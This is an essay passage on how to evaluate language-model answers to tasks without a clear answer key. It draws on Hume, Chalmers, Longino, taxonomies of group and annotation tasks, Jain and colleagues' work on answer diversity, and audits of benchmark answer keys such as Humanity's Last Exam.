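Hume's account may be circular if good art is whatever good judges like and good judges are the people who like good art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* explains that he can avoid this by identifying good judges through the five qualities. But then somebody has to decide whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons, and that person's judgement may need checking too. Hume replies that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about like any other.

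Evaluators can partly check how good a judge is by planting a flaw in an answer. They could take a sound essay about death, change the meaning of "fear" halfway through, and see which judges notice. This would test what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice fine details, but not freedom from prejudice. Good judges could still disagree, and Hume accepts that some of their differences are blameless.

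### Philosophers go on disagreeing

Philosophers still disagree about many central questions, which might suggest that philosophy has no real standards. David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), reports a 2009 survey sent to about 2,000 people at 99 leading departments, of whom about 47% replied. On free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view behind Ye's second argument. Another 14% thought we have free will but that it is incompatible with determinism, and 12% thought we have none. Across the survey's 30 questions, the only answer with more than 80% support was that the external world exists and we can know about it.

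Mathematics has done much better than philosophy. Hilbert set out 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

Chalmers attributes the difference to the premises available in each field. Mathematicians can reach surprising conclusions from axioms that nearly everyone accepts. Philosophical arguments for big conclusions almost always need a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. Philosophers who dislike a conclusion look for a premise to reject, and they usually find one. Chalmers calls the result "sophisticated disagreement". Crude versions of a view disappear, and its defenders learn what else they have to believe to keep it.

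This supports Ye, who cites Chalmers's explanation, because it shows how standards can improve a debate without ending it. Chalmers also describes "dialectical power", a quality that philosophers on both sides can recognise. An argument has it if the support for its premises does not depend too closely on the conclusion, so that it might persuade someone undecided. Ye's first argument has little dialectical power, because anyone unsure whether we have free will should also be unsure whether the feeling of authorship is accurate.

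However, Chalmers thinks that finding the truth is the main aim of much philosophy, and that philosophers cannot collectively know an answer while they disagree this much. An evaluator who grades arguments can therefore learn whether a model reasons well, but not whether it has reached the truth. The evaluator cannot just defer to the majority of philosophers either. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes persistent scepticism about settling philosophical beliefs by relying on experts' testimony, and few people would stop wondering about free will on hearing that 59% of philosophers favour one view.

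### When a community is wrong

A model's answer can meet a community's norms and still be bad. Astrologers, for example, can tell a careful horoscope from a careless one, and they correct each other's mistakes, but this doesn't make their predictions come true.

Longino has the best reply, which is that a community's agreement counts as knowledge only under certain conditions:

- it has public forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions;
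- its beliefs change in response to criticism;
- it has public standards, which are themselves open to criticism;
- its agreement comes from discussion among all relevant points of view, and not from power or from excluding dissenters.

The last condition gives people equal intellectual authority in principle, but Longino adds that an untrained person need not have it on every matter. Outsiders can also use the public standards to judge the community. Astrologers presumably fail the second condition, since wrong predictions have done little to change their beliefs.

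One of Longino's examples shows how critics can use a community's own norms to challenge its results. Some researchers claimed to have found biological causes for differences between the sexes. Scientists including Ruth Bleier and Anne Fausto-Sterling responded by pointing out faulty study designs and bad statistics, which were flaws by the standards scientists already accepted.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity as Longino defines it still amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. If so, a community could meet all four of her conditions and still be wrong. Longino can partly answer this, because she treats observation and experiment as the grounds that are hardest to overturn. A treatment that every doctor recommends can still fail in a trial. This answer helps most with the patient's question and hardly at all with the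 poem, because no trial could show that the critics are wrong.

### Whose norms count

Norms can also reflect the preferences of whoever had the power to set them. Hume unintentionally gives an example when he says that even the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, because people who have not compared many works cannot judge them. He makes this claim without indicating that he had asked any of the people it describes.

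But the remark fails Hume's own standard. He requires critics to be free of prejudice, and says that a critic from another nation has to adopt the position of a work's intended audience. Critics of the literary canon could likewise accuse its defenders of calling their own experience universal. It is hard to show that a norm is unfair without relying on another norm, so bad norms are a reason to improve our norms, not to give up on them altogether.

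But evaluators cannot avoid the problem by choosing norms that look neutral. Longino compares Kuhn's five values with a list drawn from feminist writing about science, which includes novelty and usefulness for human needs. Agreement with the data is the only value on both lists. She concludes that no such value is a mark of a good theory in every context.

Evaluators decide whom to ask about norms. Ye and colleagues adapted their system to philosophy with the help of one professor, and they recognise that other experts may see the field differently. The survey that Chalmers reports went mainly to analytic philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. Monks and hospice nurses also have norms for talking about death. The alignment essay *Societal and technological progress* rejects the assumption that communities will eventually converge on the same values. If the essay is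 right, evaluators should state whose norms a score reflects, and one question may need several scores.

### Turning norms into scores

Ye's essay describes AI that could help writers see which traditions they are working in or challenging, but it doesn't explain how to measure whether such a system succeeds. A developer with two models couldn't use it to determine which one handles philosophical questions better.

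Evaluators can at least measure how well a model works within norms. Ye and colleagues had a language model check several features of a line of reasoning, such as whether a step is clear enough that two reasonable people in the field would take roughly the same thing from it, and whether a plausible alternative is missing. On held-out written test cases, the checks matched an expert's verdicts 91% of the time. This is promising, but the team worked with only one expert in each field, and the checks cover the structure of reasoning more than its depth. Ye and colleagues also call the checks noisy.

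For work within norms, this approach is largely expert judgement with a different rubric. The two camps differ more about whether the rubric should change later. A benchmark normally keeps its criteria fixed so that scores stay comparable. The camp that looks at norms would change a criterion if somebody showed it was bad, and 60% on the old rubric would then not mean the same as 60% on the new one. Evaluators can make the scores comparable again by keeping the old answers and rescoring them, though this costs money.

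Work on norms is much harder to score because a rubric would need a standard for judging whether a norm has improved, and experts may disagree about that standard too. For now, looking at norms is more useful for designing tests than for ranking models.

### What would change for the question about death

To evaluate answers to "Should we fear death?" in this way, an evaluator would stop scoring the conclusion. One possible test uses four short answers, with a weaker and a stronger argument on each side:

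| Conclusion | Weaker argument | Stronger argument |
|---|---|---|
| We should fear death | Death is terrifying, so we should fear it. | Death takes away good experiences we would otherwise have had, and it makes sense to fear a great loss. |
| We should not fear death | Everyone dies, so there is no point in fearing it. | Something can harm us only while we exist, and it makes sense to fear only what can harm us. |

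A judge who applies philosophers' norms should prefer the stronger argument in both rows. If the judge always prefers answers from the same row, they are probably scoring the conclusion. Evaluators could use sets of answers like this one to select human judges or test an LLM judge before trusting either with longer answers.

For longer answers, a rubric could include moves that Ye and colleagues built into their system for philosophy. One is to separate the senses of "fear", such as terror, dread and sober recognition. Another is to test a claim with a thought experiment: if not existing after death harms us, why were we not harmed by not existing before birth? A chatbot that answered only that fear is not useful, without explaining why usefulness is what matters, would lose points for replacing the question.

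The evaluator would also test whether the model chooses a suitable standard. Ye points out that a person asking this question may want a rational answer or one that helps them live a meaningful life. The evaluator could pose the question once as a seminar assignment and once as a message from someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis. A good model would answer the two differently, or ask what the person wanted if it could not tell. The user could then object that logic is irrelevant. The model should either defend its approach or change it for a reason, because changing it just to please the user would be sycophancy.

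After talking to ChatGPT, one participant in Ye and colleagues' study wrote an essay on whether we should fear death. The participant then revised it after using the team's system, which lays out the decisions behind different answers. Both versions said that we should fear death, and the participant was 100% confident each time, so an evaluation that recorded only the answer and the writer's confidence would have treated them as identical. But the second version separated the possible readings of the question, answered one of them, and added a new reason, that death ends the construction of the self. The researchers did not grade the essays, so the study does not show how much better the second one was.

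## Classifications that replace the two-way split

If evaluators call every task without an answer key subjective, they group together tasks involving hate speech, the fear of death and a poem about time, though a good answer to each needs different qualities. Psychologists and media researchers were sorting tasks more finely long before ChatGPT, and Jain and colleagues have since designed a scheme for language models. These schemes use different criteria, so they don't always group the same tasks together.

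### Answers that one person can prove to the rest

In 1980, psychologist Patrick Laughlin proposed a continuum of group tasks. Intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, are at one end and have a demonstrably correct answer. Judgmental tasks, such as jury verdicts, are at the other end, and a group succeeds at them by reaching agreement. A judgmental task can still have a right answer. For example, a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but jurors often can't prove to each other which is true.

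Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions for a demonstrable answer in 1986. Levine and Smith (2013) list them in *Group Cognition*:

1. the group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer;
2. it has enough information to work out the answer within that system;
3. at least one member knows the answer and is able and motivated to demonstrate it;
4. the other members can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

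Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, so most fall somewhere between the two ends. Whether a task meets them also depends on the people involved. Strong chess players can prove to each other that a position contains a forced mate in five, but beginners who can't follow the moves have no better way to settle it than a vote.

A task's place on the continuum affects how many members have to be right before the group adopts the correct answer. One is enough for algebra problems and others whose answer is obvious once explained, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". Vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge require two ("truth-supported wins"). On judgmental tasks, the larger faction usually prevails.

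Suppose 40% of people would answer a question correctly on their own, and they work in groups of five. The chance that at least one person in a group has the right answer is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The chance that at least two do is 66%, and the chance that a majority do is only 32%. Evaluators who collect labels separately and take a majority vote need a correct majority for every task, including those where one annotator could have convinced the other four.

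Letting annotators exchange reasons can therefore improve a gold label. Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, concludes that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals. One example is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test an "if… then" rule. According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10% of people get it right alone, compared with 70% when groups exchange reasons. If groups succeeded only when a member started with the correct answer ("truth wins"), groups of five would succeed only 41% of the time, so some groups apparently work out an answer that none of their members had at the start. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* adds that the strength of a member's argument, not the member's confidence, predicts whether the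 majority will change its mind.

Discussion is riskier on judgmental tasks. Levine and Smith give four possible reasons why larger factions win: they have more arguments and speaking time, they have more power to reward and punish, people in a minority feel insecure, and the group wants to reach agreement. None of these requires the larger faction to be right. If annotators discussed "I hate boomers" before labeling it, the minority might give in, and perspectivists would lose the disagreement they want to study.

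Discussion can reduce accuracy even on questions of fact. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon had small groups judge politically relevant facts. Communication made the groups more accurate when individuals were likely to be wrong, but less accurate when individuals were likely to be right. An evaluator could protect against this by collecting each annotator's label before and after the discussion.

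Some tasks are intellective in one part and judgmental in another. In one of Laughlin's experiments, the experimenter thinks of a rule such as "diamonds" and shows the group a card that fits it, such as the four of diamonds. The group proposes a rule and tests it with another card. Members can demonstrate whether "fours" fits the cards seen so far, but if several rules fit, they can't demonstrate which to test next. Groups often choose the one with the most supporters. A doctor who has ruled out some diagnoses faces a similar choice about which of the others to investigate first.

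Telling people that a task has a right answer can change how they work on it. In experiments on choosing between job candidates, each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and so pick the weaker candidate. Levine and Smith report that this tendency is weaker when the experimenter tells the group that the task has a demonstrably correct answer. Similarly, annotators who are told that their task is subjective may try less hard to learn what the others have noticed.

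### What annotators have to draw on

Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's 1999 scheme sorts content by what people need in order to label it. Kraus and Kroll apply it to model evaluation:

- Manifest content is visible on the surface. An example is how often the name "Susan" appears in a document.
- Latent pattern content is something that guidelines can define well, though reasonable people will still sometimes differ. For example, it may be unclear what a picture shows.
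- Latent projective content requires annotators to use their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist.

If two annotators count "Susan" differently, at least one has made a mistake, and the evaluator should correct it. Kraus and Kroll want evaluators to keep and analyse disagreement about the other two kinds of content, because it may reflect real ambiguity or differences between people. They add that tired or confused annotators create noise in every task, and they suggest a small pilot study to see whether clearer instructions would remove the disagreement.

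Kraus and Kroll's own example shows why a low agreement score is a poor way to identify projective content. In it, a team is building a classifier to separate evaluative religious speech from factual speech. Kraus and Kroll expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence calling Indian religions the most peaceful is evaluative. They expect disagreement about "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" Yet they rank the sentence about peaceful religions as the most subjective of the three. Annotators can easily agree that a sentence expresses an opinion, even if they disagree with that opinion.

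The category also depends on the instructions. Röttger and colleagues asked for projective judgements when they asked people whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Under their detailed guidelines, the same posts were closer to pattern content.

The scheme has no good place for answers that are fixed but hard to see, such as the number of divisors of 196 or a subtle error in a proof. If evaluators treat these as latent content because they aren't visible on the surface, they could preserve mistakes as though they were points of view.

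### Eight kinds of task

Both of those schemes help evaluators interpret what people say about an item, whereas Jain and colleagues (2025, last revised April 2026) start from the model's answers. They study homogenisation, the tendency of models to give much the same answer where varied answers would be acceptable or wanted. Telling a knock-knock joke every time someone asks for a joke is a fault, but people want the same answer every time they ask for the largest Spanish-speaking country.

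Whether two answers are meaningfully different, which the paper calls functional diversity, therefore depends on the task. Jain and colleagues distinguish eight categories:

| Category | Example | What makes two answers meaningfully different | Can the answer be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing should differ except wording | Yes |
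| B. Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct answer | Yes |
| C. Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | A different option | Yes |
| D. Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method | Yes |
| E. Problem or design with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | A different solution or method | Partly |
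| F. Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective | Partly |
| G. Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements, such as tone, theme or structure | No |
| H. Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different point of view | No |

Separating A from D is useful because two answers to a maths problem can reach the same result and still show the reader different things. One answer to the question about 196 could list all nine divisors. Another could write 196 as 2² × 7², add one to each exponent and multiply to get 3 × 3 = 9.

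Standard measures of diversity do not account for the task. Vocabulary diversity is the fraction of distinct words in two answers that appear in only one of them. "Mexico" and "The answer is Mexico" score 0.75, because three of their four distinct words appear in only one answer. "The answer is Mexico" and "The answer is Peru" score only 0.4, or two out of five, even though only this pair gives different answers. Embedding diversity compares numerical representations of the two texts, so it captures more of their meaning, but it still measures difference the same way for every prompt.

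### Do people see the same differences?

To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators label 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers, 15 from each of seven categories, as "same" or "different". Half the annotators saw the definition for the relevant category. The other half decided only whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The researchers left out category D because several annotators said they didn't know enough maths.

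The majority verdicts of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to make most of the taxonomy's distinctions without being shown it. The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the verdicts of the group that had not seen the definitions:

| Measure | All categories | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet with the taxonomy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
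| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the taxonomy | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o with the taxonomy | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Compression diversity | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

NoveltyBench's classifier is a smaller language model trained to recognise meaningful differences in general. Compression diversity measures how much a program can shrink two texts when they are joined.

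The LLM judges did best overall, but they had an advantage because the researchers told them each prompt's correct category. The perfect scores are based on only 15 pairs each. In creative writing, embedding diversity matched people's judgments better than two of the three LLM judges did. People agreed with each other least in that category, on 74% of labels compared with 99% in categories A and B. The study is good evidence that a measure of difference should depend on the task, but much weaker evidence that an LLM judge can tell when two poems are meaningfully different.

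### Asking for the right kind of variety

Jain and colleagues also turned the taxonomy into instructions for models:

1. The model sorts the prompt into one of the eight categories.
2. The researchers add an instruction for that category. For a maths problem, it asks for different methods and says that there is one correct answer. For a poem, it asks for changes in elements such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure.
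3. The model writes several answers at once, or writes them one at a time with the earlier ones in view.

They compared this with asking for "different" answers and with temperature sampling, which repeats the original prompt and relies on the model's randomness. They used 344 prompts and five models, and collected five answers to each prompt with each method. None of the five is close to the leading models of late 2026.

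To count how many of the five answers really differed, they had LLM judges compare them in pairs and linked any two that were equivalent. Each linked group counted as one answer. If a judge matches poem 1 with poem 2 and poem 2 with poem 3, but finds no other matches, the five poems count as three, even if poems 1 and 3 have little in common. The method can therefore underestimate variety.

For problems with one solution, the new instructions produced two or three different methods, while a general request for different answers did not produce different methods. In the four partly checkable or uncheckable categories (E to H), the new instructions increased the variety of answers from all five models. They made no significant difference in categories B and C, where it is obvious what a different answer would be. For questions with one correct answer, models gave about two different answers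 on average with high temperatures and general requests, but the three commercial models consistently gave one answer with the new instructions.

Instructing a model to keep its answer the same could hide evidence that the answer is unreliable. When Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, it gave Apache Hadoop in one answer and the Eclipse Project in another. Both were wrong, as the award went to Mach, an operating system kernel, but the inconsistency was a sign that the model's answers were unreliable. The new instructions often maintained accuracy and sometimes improved it, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

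The method also depends on classifying the prompt correctly in the first step. The commercial models put 82% to 86% of prompts in the right category, but the two small open-weight models did so for only 56% and 46%. A model that mistakes a factual question for a request for opinions could be told to vary the facts.

### Does variety make answers worse?

Researchers often report that a model's answers get worse as they become more varied. Jain and colleagues argue that much of this trade-off comes from how people measure it. For GPT-4o, they found a large trade-off when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). The trade-off almost disappeared when they measured diversity with the taxonomy and quality with a checklist. It was also small for the other models, though more noticeable for the open-weight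 ones.

An LLM wrote a checklist of up to five yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and an LLM judge used it to grade each answer from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers confirmed that the questions were reasonable, but some checklists were very easy to satisfy. The only questions for a short love poem were whether it was a poem, was about love and had four lines. A bad love poem could get full marks, so a drop in quality might not show up in the grades. The checklist for a story about a boy and his dog was more demanding and included a question about whether the story avoided clichés.

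Jain and colleagues have therefore shown that the trade-off depends heavily on the measures, but they have not shown that varied poems are as good as typical ones. Expert readers could test that by comparing the two in blind pairs. In the case of the poem about time, models asked for a metaphor usually compare time to a river. The new instructions produced other images, but an experienced poetry reader would have to judge whether any of them were better.

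### Which standard an answer has to meet

An evaluator who knows that advice can vary still needs to know what makes some advice better. The University of Oregon course outline *Group Problem Solving* offers a start. It distinguishes tasks with objectively correct answers, tasks where experts define the correct answer, and tasks with only preferred answers. It also separates conflicts between viewpoints from conflicts between values.

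"Preferred" covers too much, because people can have different kinds of authority over a preference. Ye and colleagues' patient is the best judge of how much discomfort to put up with. Nobody has that authority over whether it is wrong to insult a generation. Hume thought that practised, unprejudiced critics had some authority over taste. Combining these distinctions gives five kinds of norm:

| Norm | A good answer… | What can settle a dispute |
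|---|---|---|
| Truth | fits the facts | Evidence or calculation |
| Proof or craft | meets the standards of a practice | A proof checker or experienced practitioners |
| A person's own aims | helps the person get what they want | That person, if well informed |
| Ethics | treats people as they should be treated | Reasons that others could accept, if anything |
| Taste | is worth reading, seeing or hearing | Comparison with other works, and practised judges |

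A correct proof can still be poorly crafted. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, so it meets the standards of proof, but Moshkovitz complained that it was nearly unreadable. Ethics is the hardest category to use, because people who disagree about what is right may also disagree about whose judgement to trust.

### The six prompts in each scheme

In the table below, the entries for manifest, pattern and projective content describe what someone would need to judge an answer. Some placements are debatable.

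| Prompt | Laughlin | Potter and Levine-Donnerstein | Jain and colleagues | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors of 196 | Intellective (one correct member is enough) | Closest to manifest | D. Problem with one solution | Truth, proof |
| A Spanish-speaking country | Intellective (two correct members) | Manifest | B. Many correct answers | Truth |
| Is "I hate boomers" hate speech? | Judgmental | Projective, or pattern with detailed guidelines | H. Opinion, or A if a policy settles it | Ethics, or craft if applying a policy |
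| The patient's symptoms | In between | Pattern and projective | E or H | Truth, craft, own aims, ethics |
| Should we fear death? | Judgmental | Projective | H. Opinion | Craft of argument, own aims |
| A poem about time | Judgmental | Projective | G. Creative writing | Craft, taste |

Laughlin's continuum and Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's scheme group hate speech, the question about death and the poem together, as the two-way split does. Jain and colleagues separate the poem from the other two. They also separate the two prompts that most people would call objective, which matters to anyone writing an answer key. But they would put the question about death in the same category as choosing a Mother's Day gift. Sorting by norms separates those two, because a good gift depends mainly on what the mother likes, while a good answer about death also has to hold up against objections.

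Jain and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for an evaluator who needs instructions to use right away, because it includes sentences that can go straight into a prompt for a model or an LLM judge. Laughlin's work helps evaluators decide whether annotators should talk to each other, and Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's work helps them decide whether to keep annotators' disagreements. Sorting tasks by the five norms helps most with choosing who should judge the answer. However, the norms have had no test like Jain and colleagues' user study, so we don't know how often two evaluators would sort the same task in the same way. Schemes that sort tasks by how easy they are to check, such as the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, are useful for planning but don't specify what the checker should look for.

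### When several norms apply at once

The patient's question is hard to classify under any of these schemes. Jain and colleagues put practical guidance, including health, in category E if the answers offer different solutions that can be partly checked, and in H if they offer different perspectives. Choosing H could be dangerous because the model is then instructed to express a different viewpoint in each answer. If the symptoms suggest a heart attack, the answers should not differ on whether to call an ambulance.

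The evaluator can instead divide the reply by the norm that applies to each part. The safety of a dose is a question of truth, which a pharmacist or a reference work can answer. The choice of follow-up questions is a matter of craft, so doctors should judge it. Whether a day of discomfort is worth the price of a visit depends on the patient's aims. Being honest about a frightening possibility without pressuring the patient is a matter of ethics.

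This also shows which parts of the reply should vary. The safe dose should stay the same whenever the same patient asks. Advice about whether to pay for a visit should differ between a patient who can easily afford one and a patient who can't, but it shouldn't change at random when either of them asks again. Jain and colleagues gave the model the same prompt several times, so their experiments cannot separate these two kinds of variation. An evaluator would have to write versions of the prompt for patients with different aims and compare the replies.

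The norms can also conflict. A patient with dangerous symptoms may understand the risk and still refuse to go to hospital. The evaluator then has to decide how hard a model should try to persuade the patient to go. Doctors could advise on that, but they may well disagree, and so may their patients.

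## Whether disagreement shows that there is no right answer

Doctors who disagree about how hard to press a reluctant patient may conclude that there is no right answer. The four views treat such disagreement differently. Bercovich would reject a task if two experts' checks gave different verdicts on the same solution. Perspectivists would record the disagreement, and people who measure expert judgement would usually average the two experts' scores. Those who look at norms would ask which expert had the better reasons. Each response assumes something about why the experts disagree, and evaluators can often test that assumption.

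### Two inferences with a missing premise

Disagreement among competent people does not by itself show that a question has no right answer. That conclusion also requires the premise that they would have agreed if there were one.

Disagreement suggests that a question has no single right answer when any right answer would be easy to find. If ten careful adults count the chairs in a small room and get different totals, they probably disagree about whether a stool is a chair, since they can all count. When the answer is hard to find, people may disagree only because some of them made mistakes. Two physicists can get different results from ten pages of algebra even though the algebra has a right answer.

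A question said to have "no right answer" may have many right answers, as when someone is asked to name a Spanish-speaking country, or it may leave out something the answer depends on. In either case, there can still be a fact of the matter.

Inferring that an answer is correct because people agree on it requires assuming that they probably would not have agreed on a wrong answer. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time (0.512 / 0.520). But on a trick question that each gets right only 40% of the time, a unanimous answer is right about 23% of the time (0.064 / 0.280). And if all three learned the subject from the same mistaken textbook, the second and third annotators' answers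 add no evidence.

### Audits of answer keys

Answer keys are a good test of the first inference because their writers try to leave out questions without a right answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain that they required precise, unambiguous questions and banned subjective interpretation. Even so, when they had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set.

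Easier tests can also have errors in their answer keys. MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, covers 57 subjects, many at the level of school or university exams. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error. In virology, the figure was 57%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

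One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made a few atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that scientists do not count it as part of the Earth's matter. Two chemists could agree on every property of oganesson and still disagree about the answer to this question.

The exam's developers then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if they counted every question to which even one expert objected. Some of the apparent errors turned out to be mistakes by the auditors. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer.

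Humanity's Last Exam probably has more wrong answers because of how its developers chose questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly will fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key. If the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. Human review didn't fully correct this, because the developers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

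In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions included repairs to questions and worked solutions as well as corrected answers. The team marked a question uncertain if, for example, experts could not resolve a disagreement or the team lacked the knowledge to settle the question. They did not conclude that these questions had no answer.

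In the largest recent audit in physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks and classified 308 errors. Of these, 194 were faults in the question or its reference answer, 95 were grading mistakes, and only 19 were mistakes by the model. In one grading mistake, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

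Another question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions for writing the spins to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so physicists could calculate correctly and still disagree. After an expert added the formula, the question had one answer.

These audits chose questions in different ways and counted different things, so their rates are only loosely comparable:

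| Audit | Questions covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 5,700, from all 57 subjects | About 6.5% of MMLU contains an error |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Papers contradict about 30% of the answers |
| The exam's developers | A sample of 200 | Experts disagree with 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam | 27% unchanged, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
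| Ansari and colleagues | All 50 in CMT-Benchmark (physics) | 60% faulty |

The last row covers only one of the six physics benchmarks. On four of the others, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed, so their counts do not show how common errors are in those benchmarks as a whole.

Disagreement rates for Humanity's Last Exam are in the same range as the rate for HealthBench, where physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In most of the disputes over the exam, somebody had made a mistake or left something out of the question. An evaluator who took disagreement as proof of subjectivity would therefore wrongly call much of the exam subjective.

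### When the answer key was wrong and the model was right

The benchmark in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 unpublished research problems contributed by physicists. A leading specialist could solve a typical one in about a day. Most answers are numbers or sequences that a model could not easily guess.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra gave the expected answer to 49 of the 50 problems. The team had at first marked it wrong on several more, but when they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer. A majority vote would not have found these errors if the other models had failed the same problems, but people could find them by checking the steps.

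With this way of correcting a key, people look for mistakes only where the model disagrees with the key. If the model and the physicist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number but much more likely when it is yes or no.

The problem that Astra failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, and none of the five models they tested found it. They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work with imprecise data. They also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and accepted the models' different choices. Even a benchmark of calculations can therefore contain expert errors, incomplete questions and disputes about what a question means.

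### Separating errors from differences of view

The audits relied on experts to work out what had gone wrong with each question. Researchers have also looked for more systematic methods that work without an answer key.

One such method comes from VariErr, a 2024 study in which annotators explained their labels for natural language inference and then judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own. The researchers treated a label as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. If two labels for the same item both passed this test, they treated the difference as legitimate variation.

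This method is better than treating every minority label as a mistake, because it would catch someone who clicked the wrong button and it gives a lone dissenter the chance to defend an unusual reading. But it only detects labels that people are willing to take back, so it wouldn't catch an annotator who misunderstood a word the same way both times.

In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) look for faults in the categories that annotators have to use. The annotation task is to sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they offer a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. Each kind has three yes-or-no criteria, and five language models applied all nine to 4,699 sentences.

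A criterion is unclear if it often produces nearly tied votes. The least clear was "mandatory requirement". When at least one of the five models thought it applied, they split 3 to 2 in either direction in 38.2% of cases. The researchers suggest that "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or in practice. A clearer definition might remove the ambiguity.

Annotators who have to pick one category may disagree because the categories overlap, even if they agree about everything in the sentence. For example, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" offers both performance and a good user experience. In one study, 44.6% of the sentences that fitted any category fitted at least two. A single yes from one model was enough for a sentence to fit a category, which makes this count generous, but the researchers found that the main patterns also held with stricter thresholds.

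Five human experts then sorted 389 of the sentences. They split between performance and user experience on 37.5% of the relevant sentences, compared with about 15% to 17% for the other two pairs of categories. The models had also found the most overlap between these two categories, so the method seems to identify categories that people also find hard to separate. However, Rair and colleagues acknowledge that nearly tied votes on a criterion could come from bad wording or from a legitimate difference of view.

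In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) studied 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19 from people in Ecuador and Peru. Four students scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched official health guidance, and each answer received 2.7 scores on average. On the seven main questions, a version of kappa that gives credit for near agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.70.

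The researchers then found that differences between questions explained 33.7% of the variation in the scores, differences between annotators explained 1.1%, and neither explained the remaining 65.1%. They concluded that the difficulty of the questions caused most of the disagreement. The 1.1% is good evidence that the annotators did not differ much in how strict they were, but the 33.7% does not measure disagreement. If everyone answered an easy question perfectly and failed a hard one, and the annotators scored every answer correctly, the question would explain all the variation even though the annotators never disagreed.

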